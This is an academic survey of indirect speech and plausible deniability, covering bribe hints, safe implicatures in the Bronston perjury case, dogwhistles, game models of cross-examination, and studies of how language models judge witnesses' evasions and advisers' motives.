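The last column is for a hint that 80 per cent of corrupt officers accept and that leads 10 per cent of honest ones to make an arrest. It beats silence only if more than 40 per cent of officers are corrupt. If a corrupt officer misses the hint, the driver gets the ticket he would have got anyway. If an honest officer arrests him, he loses 800 more than the ticket would have cost, while a successful bribe saves him only 150. The driver should therefore worry more about being too clear than about being too obscure. If almost every officer is corrupt, though, he does better to make an open offer than to risk a misunderstanding.

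Hinting at a bribe is better than both silence and an open offer only if honest officers need more directness than corrupt ones before they act. If both kinds are equally likely to respond to any given remark, a hint has the same expected cost as choosing at random between silence and an open offer. That cost lies between the expected costs of the two options, so one of them is always at least as good as hinting.

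Pinker and colleagues think that an honest officer usually needs a clearer offer to make an arrest than a corrupt officer needs to take a bribe. Some innocent drivers make the same vague remarks as drivers who are offering a bribe, so an officer who makes arrests for such remarks will sometimes arrest an innocent person, and may face a complaint or a lawsuit. But a corrupt officer takes risks too, since the driver may be part of a sting. If stings were common enough, corrupt officers might wait for a clearer offer than honest ones need for an arrest, and a driver who hinted would then risk arrest with little chance of a deal. A driver who is unsure can start with something harmless, such as an apology, and become more direct only if the officer seems receptive.

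### Do people hint when it pays?

In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) asked students to imagine a road trip through a former Soviet republic where police invent speeding offences. The students read what share of the local officers were honest and what a bribe, a ticket and an arrest would cost. They then divided 100 points among four possible remarks to the officer, ranging from "If I give you a fifty, will you just let me go?" to "I've really learned my lesson". They preferred vaguer wordings when more officers were honest, and more direct ones when the ticket was relatively expensive, as the model predicts.

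The students also estimated how officers would react. For each of the three veiled wordings, they thought a corrupt officer was more likely to accept the bribe than an honest officer was to make an arrest. In a similar test, 83 other people considered a scenario in which a man made a sexual advance to a colleague, veiled to varying degrees. They thought she would be more likely to accept a veiled advance if she was attracted to him than to rebuff him openly if she was offended.

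These results show that people believe hints work as the model requires, but not that hints actually do, because nobody observed real officers. The analysis also included only 23 students, and practice rounds had already taught them that an offer to the wrong officer was expensive.

A further experiment with 114 people is better evidence that hinting differs from politeness. In one scenario, an employee needed a colleague's help with a difficult analysis. When the colleague was more senior or the favour larger, participants expected more deferential wording, but most still expected the employee to ask outright, and only 21 to 34 per cent chose a hint, depending on the version. In scenarios where the speaker didn't know whether the listener would be willing, 58 per cent chose a hint for a bribe, 86 per cent for a threat and 91 per cent for a sexual advance.

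### Hints that fool nobody

The calculation doesn't explain why many students still preferred a fairly vague offer even when every officer was corrupt and an open offer would have been safe and certain to succeed. Pinker and colleagues' explanation starts with situations that carry no legal risk. A magazine writer assigned to bribe his way into busy restaurants dreaded it and used phrases like "I hope you can fit us in", although he faced no risk of arrest. A head waiter normally has authority over who sits where, and an open bribe treats him as a trader who owes a table in return for cash. If he refuses, both people have to deal with the insult.

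A hint can soften the insult even if both sides understand it. When Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, each knows what he wanted. But Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she missed the point, and Harry may wonder whether she knows that he understood her refusal. If he had asked her outright to have sex, neither would have these doubts. Both would know what he wanted, know that the other knew, and so on, which game theorists call common knowledge. Pinker and colleagues argue that people can carry on as friends when each is only privately certain of what was meant, but have to change how they treat each other once it is common knowledge.

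Lee and Pinker tested this by asking 31 students how certain the people in such stories would be. All but one said the officer would be 100 per cent certain about an open bribe. For the most thinly veiled bribe, the most common answer was 99 per cent. That small gap supports the idea that people treat plain words as different in kind from hints.

Other parts of the experiment are less convincing. Certainty about a hint fell at each further step of "he thinks that she thinks", but Lee and Pinker calculated it by multiplying the students' answers together. If someone gives 90 per cent at each of three steps, the product falls from 90 to 81 and then to 73 per cent. Any answers below 100 would produce a decline, so the only informative result is that answers about open requests stayed close to 100. Students also thought that a friend who heard about the man's advance afterwards would be more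 certain of his intentions than the woman herself, whereas Lee and Pinker had predicted that a hint would become less clear when passed on as gossip.

The students did expect a jury to be less likely to convict a driver who had used vaguer words. But none of the speakers in these experiments went on to deny anything, so the results measure how much doubt a hint leaves, not how much more a denial would add.

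### Certainty without proof

Courts convict people on less than complete certainty, so it is puzzling that a driver can get away with denying a bribe offer when the officer is 99 per cent sure it was made. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, compares the officer's position to a case from the philosophy of law. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten have bought tickets. Any given spectator is 99 per cent likely to have got in without paying, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict one on that basis, because he could easily be one of the ten.

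Peet argues that the officer is in the same position. A few drivers are naive enough to think that they can pay a fine at the roadside, and the officer can't rule out that this is one of them. The officer may be justified in being almost sure that the driver was offering a bribe, and in acting on that in many ways, without knowing it. On Peet's account, holding the driver responsible requires knowledge. The same words can therefore be deniable for one speaker and not for another. If the driver turned out to be a lawyer who specialises in traffic cases, they could hardly claim to have made that mistake.

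Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, who published a rival account in 2023, worry that reasoning like Peet's implies that listeners hardly ever know what anyone means, because almost any remark could have an unlikely second meaning. Peet thinks this conclusion is avoidable. By Dinges and Zakkou's definition, a speaker has deniability if, after a denial, the listener's evidence isn't good enough to justify a particular response, such as a formal complaint. For example, a customer's evidence might justify going to another shop but not accusing the seller of fraud.

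Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* adapts an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. A white estate agent tells a Black couple, Dan and Jasmine, that they might be more comfortable in Ashwood, a historically Black town nearby. When Dan asks whether that is because they are Black, she answers, "Oh goodness no, that has nothing to do with it." Dan finds the denial outrageous, so it isn't plausible in the ordinary sense. Camp argues that it still frustrates him because he can't pin down what the agent insinuated. Dinges and Zakkou would explain this by saying that he lacks the knowledge he needs to act on the insinuation.

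Berstler argues that some speakers have deniability even when the listener knows exactly what they meant. At a faculty meeting, Lucy tells her rival Michael, "Of course, you wouldn't like this job candidate," and he understands that she is calling him narrow-minded. If he says he is hurt, he breaks an unwritten rule of the department, which tolerates insults as long as they are implied and the conversation stays polite. Berstler calls this practice two-tracking, because the group keeps an official channel of conversation apart from an unofficial one. The rule limits open conflict, and Lucy takes advantage of it. Berstler told MIT News in 2026 that deniability is "just a byproduct" of such practices.

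Power can have a similar effect. In one of Peet's examples, a senior executive makes a lewd remark to an intern and winks. The intern knows what he meant, but would suffer for saying so. Peet sets such cases aside because more evidence wouldn't help the intern, whereas it might help the officer, who could ask the driver what he means by "take care of it".

### When an implicature is on the record

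A listener who has understood a hint may still have to show that the speaker is answerable for it. In *Strategic conversation*, Asher and Lascarides (2013) call an implicature safe when the listener can reliably treat it as a matter of public record. A safe implicature may still be false, because safety depends only on whether the speaker can defensibly deny having committed to it.

The main example comes from an American court. A lawyer asked a witness, Mr Bronston, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. Asked whether he had ever had one, he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal account, when in fact he had.

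Grice's theory has trouble explaining why a prosecutor who suspects a witness of hiding something still takes the witness's indirect reply as a "no", because the prosecutor doesn't assume cooperation. Asher and Lascarides think listeners rely instead on the expectation that conversation is coherent, so what follows a question normally answers it. On this view, a listener can draw the implicature without trusting the speaker.

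To decide whether it is safe, they treat the exchange as a game. The prosecutor doesn't know whether Bronston is evasive, meaning that he wants to mislead, or straightforward. If the prosecutor puts the reply down as a "no", he gains 2 when Bronston is straightforward and loses 2 when he is evasive. If he treats it as no answer at all, he gets 0. With a probability $p$ that Bronston is evasive, and assuming that both types would give this reply, counting it as an answer is worth

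$$2(1-p)-2p=2-4p.$$

If $p$ is 0.3, that comes to 0.8, so the prosecutor should take the reply as a "no". But this calculation leaves out what else Bronston could have said. A straightforward witness could simply have said "No". Suppose that such a witness would do so 80 per cent of the time, and an evasive one never. The absence of a plain "No" then raises the probability that Bronston is evasive from 0.3 to

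$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.68,$$

and the value of counting his reply as an answer falls to about −0.7. The implicature is natural but unsafe. In general, Asher and Lascarides count an interpretation as safe only if it remains the listener's best choice after the listener has considered a message that would have stated the same thing outright. The remedy here was to ask again and insist on a yes or no. The US Supreme Court took much the same view in 1973, when it overturned Bronston's conviction for perjury.

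A small change in wording would have made the implicature safe to rely on. If Bronston had said "Only my company had an account", "only" would have excluded someone, and after that question the obvious person was Bronston himself. He couldn't have admitted later to an account of his own without seeming to contradict himself. Implicatures are also safe when both sides want the same outcome. If a customer asks for opera tickets in the dress circle and the clerk offers two in the stalls, the customer can rely on the implicature that the dress circle has none available, because the clerk has nothing to gain by misleading a buyer.

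Awkwardly, the result of this test depends on how suspicious the listener was to begin with. If the prosecutor had thought Bronston only 10 per cent likely to be evasive, the same reasoning would have raised that to 36 per cent, and he could have kept treating the reply as a "no". Bronston's commitments would then depend partly on the prosecutor's opinion of him, which is odd for a public record. The test may be better for deciding when a listener should ask a follow-up question than for deciding what a speaker has committed to.

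### Leaving the meaning open

Bronston and the driver each have a definite message in mind and keep another in reserve. A speaker can also wait for the listener's reaction before choosing a message. Justin D'Ambrosio describes this tactic in *Manipulative underspecification* (2025) and calls it pied piping. The speaker says something with several readings, each of which they could plausibly assert or deny. After seeing how the audience responds, the speaker commits to one reading as if they had intended it all along.

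For example, a dinner guest wants to agree with his host about a film but doesn't know what the host thought of it. If agreeing is worth 1 to the guest, disagreeing is worth −1, and the host is equally likely to have loved or hated the film, then giving a definite opinion first is worth 0 on average. If the guest instead says "Well, that was quite a film", he can wait for the host's opinion and agree with it, which is worth 1. He loses this advantage if the host asks what he means before giving an opinion. If that happens half the time, and the guest then has to guess, the tactic is worth 1/2 on average.

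D'Ambrosio's own model builds on common ground, the information that people in a conversation take for granted together. If nobody objects, an ordinary assertion immediately adds its content to the common ground. In pied piping, the speaker tries to add content retroactively, so D'Ambrosio uses game theory to represent the uncertainty about what will be added. The speaker may want to avoid an argument, gain status or create an appearance of agreement.

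If the host notices that the guest's remark was vague, he can work out that the guest wanted to hear his view first. Asking what the guest meant may be the wrong question, since he may not have meant anything definite. The guest's agreement is also no evidence of his taste, because he would have agreed with either opinion.

One objection is that the tactic may not be new. The guest could have said something ambiguous and then lied about what he meant. This would explain the same behaviour using only familiar ideas, but it fits badly if the guest had no particular meaning in mind and never claims that he did.

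Philosophers also disagree about D'Ambrosio's starting point, that speakers often leave their meaning open without doing anything wrong. Someone who points at a sports car and calls it beautiful may not have settled whether he means that car or the whole model. Speaks (2024), in *Is there such a thing as felicitous underspecification?*, suggests other explanations for the philosopher Jeffrey King's examples, but doesn't claim to rule out King's own. If Speaks is right, pied piping may be less closely related to ordinary conversation than D'Ambrosio thinks. It could still work, because the guest only needs the host to be unable to tell which reading he intended.

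In *Partial speech acts*, Terkourafi (2025) describes a related way of avoiding commitment. Using two examples from American politics, she proposes that speakers sometimes perform an act such as a promise only partly, so that they can influence events without taking on all the commitments the act normally involves.

*A Theory of Manipulative Speech* (D'Ambrosio, 2025) defines manipulative speech as covertly strategic speech, in which the speaker pursues his own goals to the audience's detriment while taking care to seem cooperative. The guest fits this definition if his flattery leaves the host worse off. The driver doesn't manipulate a corrupt officer in this sense, because the officer sees what the driver wants and also gains from it.

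### Signals to part of an audience

Unlike the driver, who faces one officer of unknown type, a politician giving a speech faces supporters and opponents at the same time, and may want only some of them to catch a message. A dogwhistle is a phrase that sounds ordinary to most listeners but carries a further meaning for those who know the code. It relies on only some listeners knowing that code, whereas the driver relies on honest officers needing more proof than corrupt ones.

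Suppose 20 per cent of candidates are secretly courting an extremist group. Of these, 60 per cent use a certain phrase, compared with 10 per cent of other candidates, who use it innocently. A listener who knows the code and hears the phrase should raise the probability that the candidate is courting the group from 20 to 60 per cent, while a listener who doesn't know the code stays at 20 per cent.

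Candidates who use a coded phrase innocently give deniability to those who use it to court a group. If journalists expose the code, innocent candidates will start to avoid the phrase. Once only 1 per cent of them still use it, anyone who hears it should be 94 per cent sure that the candidate is courting the group. Candidates who want to keep their deniability then need a new phrase, which their supporters have to learn.

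In *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, Fus-Holmedal (2025) argues that deniability helps to explain why risky, manipulative political speech has become more common. She finds it in dogwhistles, racial figleaves and generic stereotypes. Racial figleaves are remarks, such as "I'm not a racist, but", that provide cover for a racist statement. Generic stereotypes are claims about a whole group that don't say how many of its members they apply to. A speaker who says that members of some group "are lazy" can reply to any counterexample that he never said all of them were.

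Listeners can exploit an ambiguous phrase too. In *Successful Communication with an Uncooperative Interpreter*, Lena Schwarz (2026) studies listeners who know what a speaker meant but choose another available reading because it suits their own aims. An opponent can do this to a candidate by claiming to hear a code in an innocent phrase. The candidate's denial is weak evidence of innocence, because a candidate who had meant the code would also deny it.

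## Public commitments and courtroom cross-examination

When the Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of Bronston, the witness with the Swiss account, Chief Justice Burger wrote that questioners are responsible for framing questions precisely enough to get the information. *Perjury Cases*, part of a U.S. Department of Justice manual on criminal cases, quotes the court's advice that a lawyer should recognise an evasion and "bring the witness back to the mark".

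Asking again is effective because each answer adds a commitment, something the speaker can publicly be held to, and later answers have to fit it. Suppose the customer asks whether the seller earns a commission on A, and the seller says, "I'm on a salary." This is true, but it falsely suggests that there is no commission. The customer then asks, "So you'd earn the same if I bought B?" Saying yes would be a lie that a colleague or a payslip could expose, and saying no would reveal the commission. A second dodge is more suspicious than the first, because a seller without a commission could have said yes.

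A speaker can also commit to a claim without believing it or noticing its purpose. In *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts*, Asher, Paul and Venant (2016) cite a malpractice trial in which a witness agreed with a series of statements from the plaintiff's lawyer. One was that the surgeon "tore apart" a nerve, and the witness said, "Correct." When he then tried to replace the phrase with "a division of that nerve", the lawyer asked whether he wanted to retract his answer. The witness knew which side the lawyer was on, but he probably didn't see the purpose of that wording until he had accepted it.

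### Message Exchange games

The signalling games described earlier don't suit this kind of exchange. When two players' interests are strictly opposed, as in the game where Alice wins if Bob guesses the coin wrong, cheap talk conveys nothing in equilibrium. A lawyer and a hostile witness would then have no reason to talk. Asher and colleagues argue that such speakers talk to win over a third party, called the jury. This can be a real jury, the voters watching a debate or, in a private quarrel, one of the speakers.

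Signalling games also include only one reason for accepting a misleading answer, that the speaker is likely enough to be honest, but there can be others. Suppose A asks B for help with moving house on Thursday afternoon, and B replies, "I have a very important meeting on Thursday." The meeting is in the morning, and A suspects this. A may still say "too bad", because asking outright might provoke B into an angry lie. B can rely on A's reluctance to ask and give the evasive answer even though he knows that A doesn't believe him.

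In a Message Exchange game, two players take turns, and each turn is any finite series of moves, such as answering a question, explaining an earlier claim or correcting the other player. The game has no last turn. Each player's goal is a set of conversations that count as a win, and a winning strategy leads to one of them whatever the other player says. The physicist Richard Feynman reportedly had such a strategy for his lectures. He would open by asking the students what to discuss that day, then steer whatever they suggested towards the topic he had prepared.

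Real conversations end, but the speakers usually can't tell who will have the last word. If they could, the witness would be free to evade the final question, since the lawyer couldn't punish him with a follow-up, and the lawyer would have no reason to ask it. The question before it would then be the last one that mattered, and the same argument would apply to each earlier question, until the lawyer had no reason to ask any. Without a known last turn, the argument can't begin, and an evasive witness always has to consider that another question may follow.

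Asher and colleagues conclude that a player can win only by having a reply to every attack, and that a player who repeats the same move on three or more successive turns can't win. In their example, reporters at a 2008 press conference asked whether somebody else had bought suits for Senator Coleman. His spokesman, Sheehan, replied, "The Senator has reported every gift he has ever received." The first time, this could pass for an indirect "no". But as Sheehan kept repeating it in response to follow-up questions, it became more and more plausible that the true answer would embarrass the senator.

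Opponents can attack an implicature as well as a literal claim. In the 1988 vice-presidential debate, Dan Quayle said that he had as much experience in Congress as Jack Kennedy had when he ran for president. Lloyd Bentsen, who had served with Kennedy, told Quayle that he was "no Jack Kennedy". Quayle had compared only their experience, so he could have denied claiming to be Kennedy's equal. Instead he called the remark unfair, which left the attack unanswered.

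### How the jury scores a turn

Asher and colleagues represent the jury's judgement of player $i$ on turn $k$ with a product:

$$\|\tau_k\|_i=\big(\mathrm{COH}_i(k)+\mathrm{RES}_i(k)\big)\times\mathrm{CONS}_i(k)\times P_k(\mathrm{Good}_i)\times\mathrm{win}_i(k).$$

| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{COH}$ (coherence) | Whether the turn connects to something already said | 1 or −1 |
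| $\mathrm{RES}$ (responsiveness) | Whether it connects to the opponent's last turn | 1 or −1 |
| $\mathrm{CONS}$ (consistency) | Whether the player has avoided self-contradiction | 1, or 0 from the first contradiction onwards |
| $P(\mathrm{Good})$ (credibility) | How likely the jury thinks it is that the player is trustworthy | 0 to 1 |
| $\mathrm{win}$ (chance of winning) | Whether the player's goal is still within reach | 1 or 0 |

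Suppose a witness has a credibility of 0.8. A coherent, responsive and consistent answer scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, provided he can still achieve his goal. If he ignores the question and continues an earlier point, coherence and responsiveness cancel out and he scores 0. Each successful attack by the lawyer multiplies the witness's credibility by a factor below 1. If that factor is 1/2, two attacks reduce the score of a good answer from 1.6 to 0.4.

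To win, a player needs a long-run average above 1/2. A witness who always answers coherently and responsively therefore needs a credibility above 1/4 in the long run, however well he began. If he contradicts himself once, all his later turns score 0 and he loses. This rule is harsher than most real juries, who can forgive a slip of memory.

Anyone with a transcript can check testimony for coherence, responsiveness and contradictions. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) point out in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* that the last two terms, credibility and whether the witness can still win, are much harder to measure. A juror's view of a witness may depend on prejudices that appear nowhere in the transcript. The same answer can also raise or lower credibility. For example, the social scientist Richard Ofshe, testifying as an expert on police coercion, admitted that a court had once rejected a line of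 testimony connected with his work. Jurors could have doubted his expertise or admired his candour. Working out whether a witness can still win would require knowing all the ways the conversation might continue and which of them the witness would count as a success.

The function also does not capture some differences that matter to the listener. In one of the West Memphis Three trials, the defence called Ofshe to argue that the police had coerced the defendant's statement. He agreed with the prosecutor that he had found no sign of the officers yelling or being degrading, but he also said that their questions had specified what the answers should be. The first answer helps the prosecution and the second helps the defence, but both are coherent, responsive and consistent, so the jury function gives them the same score unless the jury's view of Ofshe's credibility changes between them.

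### Scoring an expert witness

Strategic Dialogue Assessment replaces the terms nobody can observe with judgements a reader can make from the transcript. Zheng and colleagues first classify the commitment in each answer, given the question, as beneficial, neutral or detrimental to the witness's side, or note that the answer contains no commitment that addresses the question. They then use violations of Grice's maxims as a rough guide to credibility, and leave out the chance of winning.

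Each violation has a weight: 0.4 for relevance, 0.4 for manner and 0.2 for quality, which here also covers quantity. If $m$ is the sum of the weights for the maxims that an answer violates, the scores are as follows:

| Commitment | Benefit to the witness | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 1 | $m$ |
| Neutral | 0.5 | $0.5m$ |
| Detrimental | $m$ | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 |

So an unclear or irrelevant answer weakens a helpful claim, but it also softens a damaging admission. Four of Ofshe's answers under cross-examination show how this works:

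| Question | Answer | Classification | Benefit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was coercive? | The questions specified what the answers should be. | Beneficial, no violation | 1 | 0 |
| Do the statements show officers supplying a detail of the crime? | "Perhaps there is no such record." | Detrimental, unclear | 0.4 | 1 |
| Did you talk to Mr Smith for three hours? | No, for as long as it took to produce the transcript. | Neutral, one violation | 0.5 | 0.2 |
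| What coercive tactics do you allege? | I first need to break the interrogation down. | None | 0 | 0.5 |

Over the four answers, Ofshe gains 1.9 and loses 1.7. If he had answered the second question with a plain "no", he would have received the same penalty of 1 without the benefit of 0.4.

A contradiction adds a penalty of 0.2 times all the benefit the witness has accumulated, including the benefit of the current answer. The more a witness has gained from earlier answers, the larger this penalty is, but a contradiction no longer makes him lose the game.

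With these weights, the penalty may be too small. If Ofshe had answered the second question with a clear and helpful claim that contradicted his earlier testimony, his total benefit would have been 2, so he would have gained 1 and lost only 0.4. If one simply subtracts penalties from benefits, a witness does better by contradicting himself than by making a plain admission until his total benefit reaches 10. A real witness who did this would be easy for the opposing lawyer to attack.

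Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are somewhat arbitrary and say they are interested in correlations, not absolute values. Contradictions were also rare in their data, so this weight probably had little effect on their results. A more serious simplification is that every detrimental commitment has the same value, so a confession would count no more than an admission that one earlier case had gone badly.

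### What readers of the transcripts agreed on

Zheng and colleagues collected cross-examinations from the American trials of the West Memphis Three in 1994, O. J. Simpson in 1995, and the Enron executives Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling in 2006. The collection contains 3,325 question-answer pairs, including 2,025 from the Simpson trial and only 74 from the Enron trial. A journalist and two linguistics students annotated about 800 turns from the point of view of a juror. All three annotated the same cross-examination of around 150 turns, so that the researchers could compare their judgements, and then divided up the rest.

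The annotators agreed reasonably well about the type of commitment each answer made, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much less about which side came out ahead on each turn, scoring 0.29. People can apparently agree that an admission hurts a witness and still disagree about whom to believe. The annotators identified contradictions consistently only about a quarter of the time.

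To test whether the scores were meaningful, the researchers used each annotator's benefit and penalty scores to predict which side that annotator thought had won the turn. The predictions were right 74.6 per cent of the time. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.80, meaning that if one picks a turn the witness won and a turn he lost, there is an 80 per cent chance that the prediction favours him more strongly in the turn he won. Predictions were better when annotators said that logical arguments had decided the turn, and worse when they gave emotional reasons.

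These results link two opinions held by the same annotator. An annotator who had just marked an answer as damaging to the witness would naturally say that the lawyer had won the turn. The results do not predict a jury's verdict.

The researchers also asked language models directly who had won each turn, and the best model reached an AUC of 0.68. Comparing the models with the formula is unfair to the models, because they had only the text, while the formula used the labels that the annotator had given to the same turn. The annotators often disagreed about who had won, so nobody could have predicted each annotator's opinion very accurately from the transcript alone.

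A comparison with friendly questioning suggests why counting evasions isn't enough. Detrimental commitments and maxim violations were rare when a witness's own side asked the questions and more common under cross-examination, but even there most answers obeyed the maxims. A witness with something to hide has good reason to sound cooperative, because it makes him more credible. The researchers had transcripts of both kinds of questioning for only one witness, though, so they call this contrast illustrative.

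### Models that notice evasion but misjudge its effect

Zheng and colleagues tested twelve model set-ups from 2024 to mid-2025 on the annotators' task. They were GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched on and off, and eight open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results describe only that generation.

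| Judgement | Agreement among annotators | Average agreement of models with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of relevance | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Violation of manner | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Violation of quality | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Type of commitment | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Benefit score | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty score | 0.66 | 0.13 |

The models seem to recognise maxim violations as well as people do, but to be poor at identifying whom an answer helps. The evidence for the first result is weaker than it looks, because violations were rare and a model could agree with the annotators most of the time by reporting none. On the West Memphis defence witnesses, every model scored exactly 0.93 for quality, as they would have if they had all labelled every answer honest.

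The failure on commitments is harder to dismiss, though models varied widely around the average. On the same witnesses, Gemini with reasoning scored 0.41 for the type of commitment, while several of the smallest models scored about 0. Larger models generally did better. Models trained to reason at length were somewhat worse than their ordinary counterparts at judging penalties. Adding examples and extra guidelines to the prompt made little difference.

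One transcript shows how the extra reasoning could go wrong. Asked how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert, Ofshe mentioned the single case in which a line of testimony was rejected. A model first called this answer detrimental. It then reasoned that he had limited the damage by mentioning only one case and giving some context, wavered several times, and finally called the answer beneficial. It had confused making an admission less harmful with making it helpful. In other cases, models seemed to treat any "yes" as good for the witness, even when the lawyer had designed the question to get that answer. Zheng and colleagues caution, however, that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

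### When the aims are known in advance

The defence had called Ofshe, and the annotators could see each witness's role next to the transcript, so they never had to work out what he wanted. Zheng and colleagues assume that witnesses share the aims of the side that calls them, while recognising that an expert may have no personal stake in the outcome. The task therefore tests whether readers can tell how well an answer serves an aim they already know, not whether they could have discovered that aim themselves.

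A listener may be able to do only one of these. The customer can see that "A has the longer battery life" helps to sell A without knowing whether the seller earns a commission. Another customer might have heard about the commission from a friend but not notice that the seller has avoided saying what B costs.

The scores also don't distinguish a sincere expert from a partisan one. If Ofshe believed that the police had coerced the defendant, he would have made many of the same beneficial commitments as an expert who would have said anything for a fee. A listener who didn't know a witness's aim could score the same answers under several possible aims and see which aim they served best. But a truthful witness can look partisan whenever the truth favours one side, which is the same problem as with the seller who recommends A when A really is the better product.

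Inferring aims from commitments also requires a theory of how people choose what to say. Asher and Lascarides developed a logic for this that links public commitments to private beliefs, desires and intentions. It approximates the game-theoretic rule that people choose the action with the highest expected payoff, but it can be used even when speakers' preferences are only partly known or change during the conversation.

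A listener may know a speaker's general aim without knowing the plan behind a particular answer. A witness might concede a small point to avoid a worse question later, much as the narrator of King David's story may have confessed to one crime to protect a more important claim. The annotators marked such answers as detrimental because the instructions asked only about the immediate effect. In the Enron trial, the defence asked Andrew Fastow, the company's former finance chief, whether he was suggesting that other senior managers had committed fraud to profit from their shares. He replied, "Are you asking me?" This reply counts as no commitment and receives a penalty, although it may have given him time to think or made the lawyer rephrase the question.

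### Questions that expose an unhelpful partner

Outside court, a questioner often doesn't know whether the other person is trying to help or mislead them. In *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue*, Sicilia, Healy and colleagues (2022) studied how to question someone who may be lying while also completing another task. They adapted GuessWhat?!, a game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a target object in a picture. In their version, the player who answers is sometimes trying to mislead the questioner. At the end, the questioner guesses both the target and whether the other player was helping.

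Sicilia and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, questions aimed only at finding the object will also expose the deceivers, so the questioner doesn't have to divide the questions between the two tasks. Their proof relies on comparing two methods of guessing the object from the same answers.

For example, suppose half the answerers are deceivers. With a helpful answerer, each method is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the two methods disagree in at most 20 per cent of games. With a deceiver, one method is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, so they disagree in at least half of games. A questioner who suspects deceit whenever the methods disagree will be wrong about the answerer at most 35 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

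In general, if $p$ is the share of deceivers, the questioner's error in detecting them is at most

$$p+E(o)-\big[p\,E_D(o')-(1-p)\,E_H(o')\big]+C.$$

Here $E(o)$ is how often the first method gets the object wrong overall. $E_D(o')$ and $E_H(o')$ are how often the second method gets it wrong with deceivers and with helpful answerers. $C$ is a margin that shrinks as the questioner learns from more games. With the figures above and a negligible $C$, the limit is 0.5 + 0.25 − (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.35.

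Better questions reduce mistakes with helpful answerers. Sicilia and colleagues call a deceiver "effective" if the choice of questions barely affects how often the questioner gets the object wrong. Against effective deceivers, better questions therefore widen the gap in error rates between helpful and deceptive answerers. In the example, if both methods' error with helpful answerers fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the limit would fall from 35 to 30 per cent.

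The limit is uninformative when the two methods are wrong equally often with deceivers, because it is then never below $p$, and a questioner could do as well by assuming that everybody is helpful. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that the two tasks go together, but it doesn't guarantee that the questioner will detect many deceivers.

The researchers collected examples of deception by paying people to mislead an automated questioner in 3,746 games. The questioner found the right object in only 19 per cent of them, compared with about 52 per cent for similar questioners with cooperative partners. Some people contradicted the truth every time, and others chose a different object and answered as if it were the target. The deceiver gave the same answer to every question in 19 per cent of games.

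Sicilia and colleagues then trained software to deceive in the same way. The questioner got the object wrong in 75.6 per cent of games when the software could use the earlier questions and answers, and in at most an estimated 74.9 per cent when it had only the latest question. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that deceivers have to keep track of their commitments, whereas an honest answerer can judge each question by the facts. An earlier study had found that cooperative answerers did not need this history.

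Questioners trained only to find the object became better at both finding it and detecting deceivers than questioners without this training. Those trained only to detect deceivers became poor at finding the object, and in some conditions did little better than random guessing. Training for both goals produced results in between. No style of questioning made much difference to success against the deceivers, as the theory assumes.

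These questioners had an advantage over a customer, because they learned from games labelled as honest or deceptive and were then tested against the same kind of deceiver. The deceivers also tried to ruin the questioner's whole task. A seller who gives good advice about everything except the one product that earns a commission would be much harder to tell apart from an honest seller, because the customer would be mostly satisfied.

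## Language models as judges of other speakers' motives

A customer who doubts a seller can now ask a language model about the sales talk, or send an AI agent to do the shopping. As the listener, the model then has to judge how far to trust someone who may be earning a commission. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* They used a counting game, real advertisements, and scenarios about credit cards, houses and medicines that Oktar and colleagues had given to people. The models they tested came out in 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

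### Spied answers and referral bonuses

A vigilant listener should treat advice differently from information learned by accident. In the counting game, which Wu and colleagues adapted from an experiment on people, two players looked at images of blue and yellow circles and worked out how many more there were of one color than the other. Player 1 had easy images and Player 2 had hard ones with the same answers. After making a first guess, Player 2 saw a number from Player 1 and could revise the guess. The number was either advice, which Player 1 could choose freely, or Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 had "spied". The players shared the reward in some versions and competed for it in others.

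GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. As Player 2, both models moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when they competed. People moved 34 per cent of the way towards advice and 37 per cent towards a spied answer. When the models reasoned step by step first, they moved more than 60 per cent of the way in three of the four combinations of model and information type (advice or spied answer). A large move towards a spied answer may be sensible, since Player 1 had the easier images, but at least one of those three combinations involved advice, which a competitor has reason to falsify.

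In the next experiment, ten language models rated the recommended option for the same 16 combinations of adviser and incentive as Oktar and colleagues' participants did. The rational model of vigilance again made its predictions from each rater's own judgements of the advisers and incentives.

| Model | Correlation with people's answers | Correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 |
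| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.64 | 0.33 |

Three small open models scored between 0.27 and 0.70 against people's answers. The reasoning models did worse than the other large models, especially when helping a user who had received the advice. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when it received the advice itself and −0.14 when it helped a user. The researchers ran the reasoning models only 10 times in each condition, and most of the others 40 or more times, so chance may account for some of the gap.

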